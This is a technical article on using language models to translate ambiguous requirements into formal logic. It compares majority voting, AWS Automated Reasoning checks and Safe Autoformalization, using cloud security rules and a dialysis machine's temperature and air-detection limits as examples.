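Earlier work in mathematics also chose formulas by agreement. In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models formalize each math problem ten times and favored formulas from the largest group of equivalent ones. For example, one problem multiplies the recurring decimal 0.666… by 6. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the decimal as 2/3 twice, as 0.66 once and as 0.6666 once. Only the two correct formulas, the two with 2/3, were equivalent, so they formed the largest group.

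Group size alone can't rule out a trivial formula. The statement "4 = 4" is logically equivalent to the correct formalization of this problem, because both are true. So Li and colleagues added a second score for how closely a back-translation of each formula resembles the original wording. The table shows how often GPT-4's selected formula was correct on two sets of problems.

| How the formula was selected | MATH | miniF2F |
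|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 ranks its own formulas | 37.5% | 32.9% |
| Largest group | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| Largest group and back-translation | 45.3% | 43.6% |

The method assumes that all correct formalizations are equivalent. This is reasonable for a math problem with one intended meaning, but an ambiguous requirement can have several faithful formalizations that are not equivalent. The group sizes then reflect how often the model uses each reading, which may have little to do with what the author meant.

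For the logging rule that Acar and Goldweber studied, choosing a formula from the largest group lets violations through. That group, with four of the ten formulas, accepts a web interface with no methods, while the second largest, with three, rejects it. On Amazon's cloud, an interface without logging violates the rule.

Taking a majority vote over more samples doesn't help when the model favors the wrong reading, because a larger vote more reliably returns the reading the model favors. Suppose a requirement has two readings and the model uses the intended one 40% of the time. A majority of five samples picks the intended reading 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it only 15% of the time.

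Having a model choose the formula can help if the model has information that the vote ignores. Universal Self-Consistency, a method from 2023, gives a model the original text and all the candidate formulas, and prompts it to pick the one most consistent with the others. The prompt can also include background information about the system. But the model is instructed to choose by consistency, so a common misreading still has an advantage.

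### Abstaining when translations disagree

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that withholds a verdict when translations disagree. It checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works. A language model first turns the policy into logical rules, which experts can review. The service then handles each question and answer as follows:

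1. Three language-model calls separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. For example, the premises might be that an employee works full time and has 18 months of service, and the claim that the employee can take parental leave.
2. A solver compares the translations and gives each one a confidence score, the share of translations that support it.
3. If the score is below a threshold, by default three out of three, the service returns "translation ambiguous".
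4. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the claim follows from the premises and the policy.

An ambiguous result can still help someone resolve the ambiguity later. According to *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the result includes up to two competing translations and up to two situations in which they differ. AWS suggests using these to improve variable descriptions, merge overlapping variables, or ask the user for clarification. With a limit of two translations, the service couldn't show all three readings of the temperature range at once.

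An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%, but they define soundness as the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions, of which 1,131 concerned valid answers. A model generated the rules, and no expert reviewed them.

| Agreement required | Wrong approvals | Valid answers confirmed | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
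|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one translation) | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Two of three | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Three of three | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 5.6% | 99.4% |

At the strictest setting, the service failed to confirm 85% of valid answers. About one in 18 of the answers it did approve was wrong, which is much less impressive than the 99.4% figure. Compared with a single translation, requiring full agreement removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones.

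Disagreement between translations explains only part of the low confirmation rate, because even a single translation failed to confirm 72% of valid answers. Poor policy rules are another likely cause. In a separate test on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. The service then confirmed 20 of 44 valid answers, up from 11, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. Only about a third of the test cases were kept out of the correction work, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

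The comparison also covers only the chatbot's answer, but the policy itself can be ambiguous. The airline's policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours without making clear whether passengers who traveled anyway qualify. If the rules contain the wrong reading, the service can approve a wrong answer even when three translations of that answer agree.

An engineer can use the same procedure for requirements, accepting a formula only when enough samples agree and otherwise leaving the requirement unverified. This detects ambiguity when the samples disagree, but misses it when they all share the same default reading. AWS also warns that a "valid" verdict covers only what the variables can express. In its example, a student claims to be allowed to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If no variable records whether the note is fake, the service might approve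 the claim.

### Finding a formula that is safe under several readings

Abstaining leaves a requirement unverified even when one formula would be acceptable under every plausible reading. *Safe Autoformalization* is Acar and Goldweber's method for finding such a formula. What counts as acceptable depends on how the engineer will use it:

- To *enforce* a formula is to reject any system that violates it. The formula must imply the intended meaning, so that it never permits something the author wanted to forbid.
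- To *rely on* a formula is to assume that someone else's system obeys it. The intended meaning must imply the formula, so that the engineer doesn't assume more than the author required.

Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." The company that runs the service enforces the rule, and its customers rely on it. A model might produce four formalizations:

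| Name | What every request must have |
|---|---|
| TLS and token | Mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, and a signed token authorizing payments |
| TLS and allowlist | Mutual TLS and an approved network address |
| TLS | Mutual TLS |
| Credential | Any valid credential, such as a certificate, token or key |

One formula is stronger than another if it implies the other but is not implied by it, so it permits fewer situations. "TLS and token" and "TLS and allowlist" are both stronger than "TLS", which is stronger than "credential". Neither of the two strongest formulas implies the other.

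The method has five steps:

1. Generate formulas and group the equivalent ones.
2. Have a solver work out which groups imply which others.
3. Search downward from the strongest formulas. Before each move to a weaker formula, a language model judges whether all the extra situations it permits satisfy the original rule. If not, the search doesn't make that move.
4. Search upward from the weakest formulas. Before each move to a stronger formula, the model judges whether the rule guarantees everything that the stronger formula adds.
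5. Combine the results into a formula for the gap between the two searches.

The downward search ends with the weakest formulas that are safe to enforce, and the upward search ends with the strongest formulas that are safe to rely on. The intended meaning lies between them.

During a move, the model checks only the difference between the two formulas against the rule and any background information. If A is stronger than B, B permits everything A permits, plus the situations described by "B and not A", which the solver works out. If A is safe to enforce and all those extra situations satisfy the rule, B is safe to enforce too.

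Suppose the payment service must have at least two independent layers of authentication. The downward search accepts both "TLS and token" and "TLS and allowlist". It can't move from either one to "TLS", because that would leave a single layer. The upward search starts at "credential" and moves to "TLS". It stops there because the rule doesn't specify the second layer. The gap is what the upward result permits and the downward results don't:

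TLS ∧ not (TLS and token) ∧ not (TLS and allowlist)

This formula describes a service where every request uses mutual TLS, but at least one request lacks a token and at least one comes from an address outside the allowlist. Such a service might have a different second layer that none of the formulas mention. This raises the question, "Must the second layer be a token or an allowlist, or does any independent layer count?" Until someone answers, the company can enforce either of the two strong formulas.

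Different background information can lead both searches to the same formula. Suppose the service handles card payments on an open network, where no allowlist can cover every legitimate customer, and an industry standard requires proof of authorization for payments. Both searches then end at "TLS and token", so no clarification question remains.

In the two-layer example, the step from "credential" to "TLS" in Acar and Goldweber's upward search looks wrong. They justify it on the grounds that two layers require at least one strong mechanism such as mutual TLS, but a token and an allowlist would also be two layers. A customer who relied on mutual TLS could therefore be mistaken, and the gap formula would leave out this possibility.

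### Tests on cloud security rules

For 20 of Acar and Goldweber's 64 cloud rules, the ten formulas weren't all equivalent. An expert deployed example configurations to confirm what each of these 20 rules allows, then judged the formula each method selected.

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejected every formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 (25%) | 0 |
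| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 (10%) | 0 |
| Same judge, without the ordering | 6 | 3 | 5 (25%) | 6 |
| Safe Autoformalization | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With no failures in 20 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence. The difference from Universal Self-Consistency, which failed twice, could also be due to chance.

The third row suggests that the ordering matters. The same model judged each formula as a whole, and the program returned the weakest one that passed. In six cases the model rejected every formula, including the correct one. In three it contradicted itself by accepting a weak formula and rejecting a stronger one that implies it.

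A larger test used 152 statements, drawn from the same 64 rules and altered versions of them. A model flagged 13 of the selected formulas as suspicious, and the researchers checked them by hand. Three were unsafe because the judge had accepted a move it should have rejected. In the other ten cases, none of the available formulas was safe to enforce.

The researchers count those ten as abstentions, which makes at least 149 of 152 selections safe (98.0%) if the unflagged selections were all sound. But the program returned a formula in all ten cases. If those cases don't count as safe, the figure drops to 139 (91.4%). Nobody inspected the unflagged selections, so both figures could be too high.

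The program returned unsafe formulas because it starts from the strongest ones without checking them. The published theory avoids this by starting from a formula that permits nothing, so even the strongest candidate must pass a check. When all ten samples agree, there is only one group and there are no moves to judge, so the program also returns the shared reading unchecked. Engineers using the method should add the missing check.

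### What the judge must get right

A selected formula is guaranteed to be safe only if the model never accepts a false step. Wrong rejections are less serious, because they only end a search early. The company then enforces a stricter formula than necessary, or the customer relies on a weaker one. Acar and Goldweber proved this with the proof assistant Lean, but the proof can't show that a model judges an English sentence correctly.

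To estimate how often the model was wrong, they treated the expert's formulas for the 20 rules as the intended meanings and had a solver check the 30 steps the model had accepted. Twenty-two steps were correct, one was wrong, and the solver couldn't decide the other seven because the necessary background facts were written only in English. The wrong step didn't affect any of the selected formulas.

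Two of the three unsafe selections in the larger test concerned versions of a rule that an encryption setting must be "ENABLED". The model also accepted the lowercase "enabled", which doesn't turn encryption on. The third concerned a rule that ended with "(Node.js and Python only)". The model interpreted this to mean that the rule didn't apply to other programming languages, so the selected formula permitted Java configurations that can't be deployed.

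The researchers call this last reading "textually defensible", so the judge silently chose one reading of an ambiguous phrase, which is the problem the method is supposed to solve. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the formulas, judged the steps and flagged suspicious results, so a misreading could pass through every stage. Using a different model as the judge might catch some of these errors, although different models often default to the same readings.

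### The strict side on the dialysis machine

An engineer can also get a strict formula without a judge by joining all the candidate formulas with "and". The combined formula permits only what every candidate permits. In the larger test, it was at least as strict as the judge required in all 152 cases. Such a formula is easy to find, but it may be far stricter than necessary.

For the temperature range, joining the three readings gives the exclusive range, 33 < T < 40. If the software enforces this range for the temperature setting, staff can choose only settings that all three readings permit. A fourth reading, which none of the samples used, includes 33°C and excludes 40°C, and it permits these settings too. Staff can't choose exactly 33°C or 40°C, but that should rarely matter when the usual setting is 37°C.

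An engineer who relies on the range should instead use the wider range. For example, someone choosing tubing for the fluid should assume that staff may set any temperature from 33 to 40°C, including both ends. The two readings differ only when T = 33 or T = 40, the two cases the engineer would have asked a clinician about.

Choosing the stricter formula doesn't settle whether the range limits the setting or the measured temperature. A formula combining the two readings would require both values to stay within the range. The software can refuse a setting, but it can't prevent a faulty heater from warming the fluid to 40.5°C. No program could guarantee the combined formula under all conditions, so the engineer still needs an answer.

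The two rules about air in the blood, whose flow ranges meet at 200 mL/min, reveal a different problem. If both ranges include that flow, the formulas are as follows, with the limits in mL:

(0 ≤ flow ≤ 200) → limit = 0.2

(200 ≤ flow ≤ 400) → limit = 0.3

Here the strict choice is to *include* the endpoint, because a rule that applies to more flows demands more. But making this choice for each rule separately produces a contradiction:

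| 0.2 mL rule includes 200 | 0.3 mL rule includes 200 | Limit at exactly 200 mL/min |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both 0.2 and 0.3 mL, which is impossible |
| Yes | No | 0.2 mL |
| No | Yes | 0.3 mL |
| No | No | None |

Under the logical definition, the contradictory pair is safe to enforce because it permits no situation with a flow of 200 mL/min, and so no violation at that flow. A real pump, though, passes through 200 when it speeds up from 150 to 250 mL/min. Excluding the endpoint from both rules, as in the temperature range, removes the contradiction but leaves the machine with no air limit at 200 mL/min.

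An ordinary consistency check would miss the contradiction. Hall and Eiers check a set of requirements by using a solver to look for a situation that satisfies all of them. A flow of 100 with a limit of 0.2 mL satisfies both air rules, so the solver reports no problem. To find the contradiction, the engineer has to add "flow = 200" to the query.

Treating each number as a maximum would also remove the contradiction. At a flow of 200, a limit of 0.2 mL satisfies both "at most 0.2" and "at most 0.3". But this changes the requirements, since the machine could then use a limit of 0.1 mL, or even zero, at any flow. With a lower limit, the machine detects smaller amounts of air but also raises more alarms. If these alarms stop the blood pump, as some of the machine's alarms do, false alarms are also a risk. Mashkoor warns that blood can clot when the flow stops during a power failure, causing blood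 loss. The lower limit may still be better, but someone with medical knowledge should decide.

### When strictness can replace an answer

Before using a strict formula in place of an answer, an engineer should test it together with the other requirements:

1. Join the plausible readings with "and", and add the result to the rest of the specification.
2. For each situation where the readings differ, ask the solver whether the specification still permits it.
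3. If it doesn't, check whether the system can avoid that situation without losing a function that users need.
4. Check whether the strict formula makes the system stop, raise an alarm or take some other action more often, and whether that could cause harm.

The exclusive temperature range passes. It rules out settings of 33 and 40°C, but staff can choose a nearby value and the machine doesn't have to do anything new. The two inclusive air rules fail at step 3, because the machine can't avoid a flow of 200 mL/min.

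If a strict formula passes, the engineer should record the readings it excludes, so that they can relax the formula if a later answer allows it. If the formula fails, the engineer should abstain on that requirement and mark every proof that depends on it as provisional. The rest of the specification can still go to the verifier, but the machine shouldn't treat patients until someone has decided which air limit applies at 200 mL/min.
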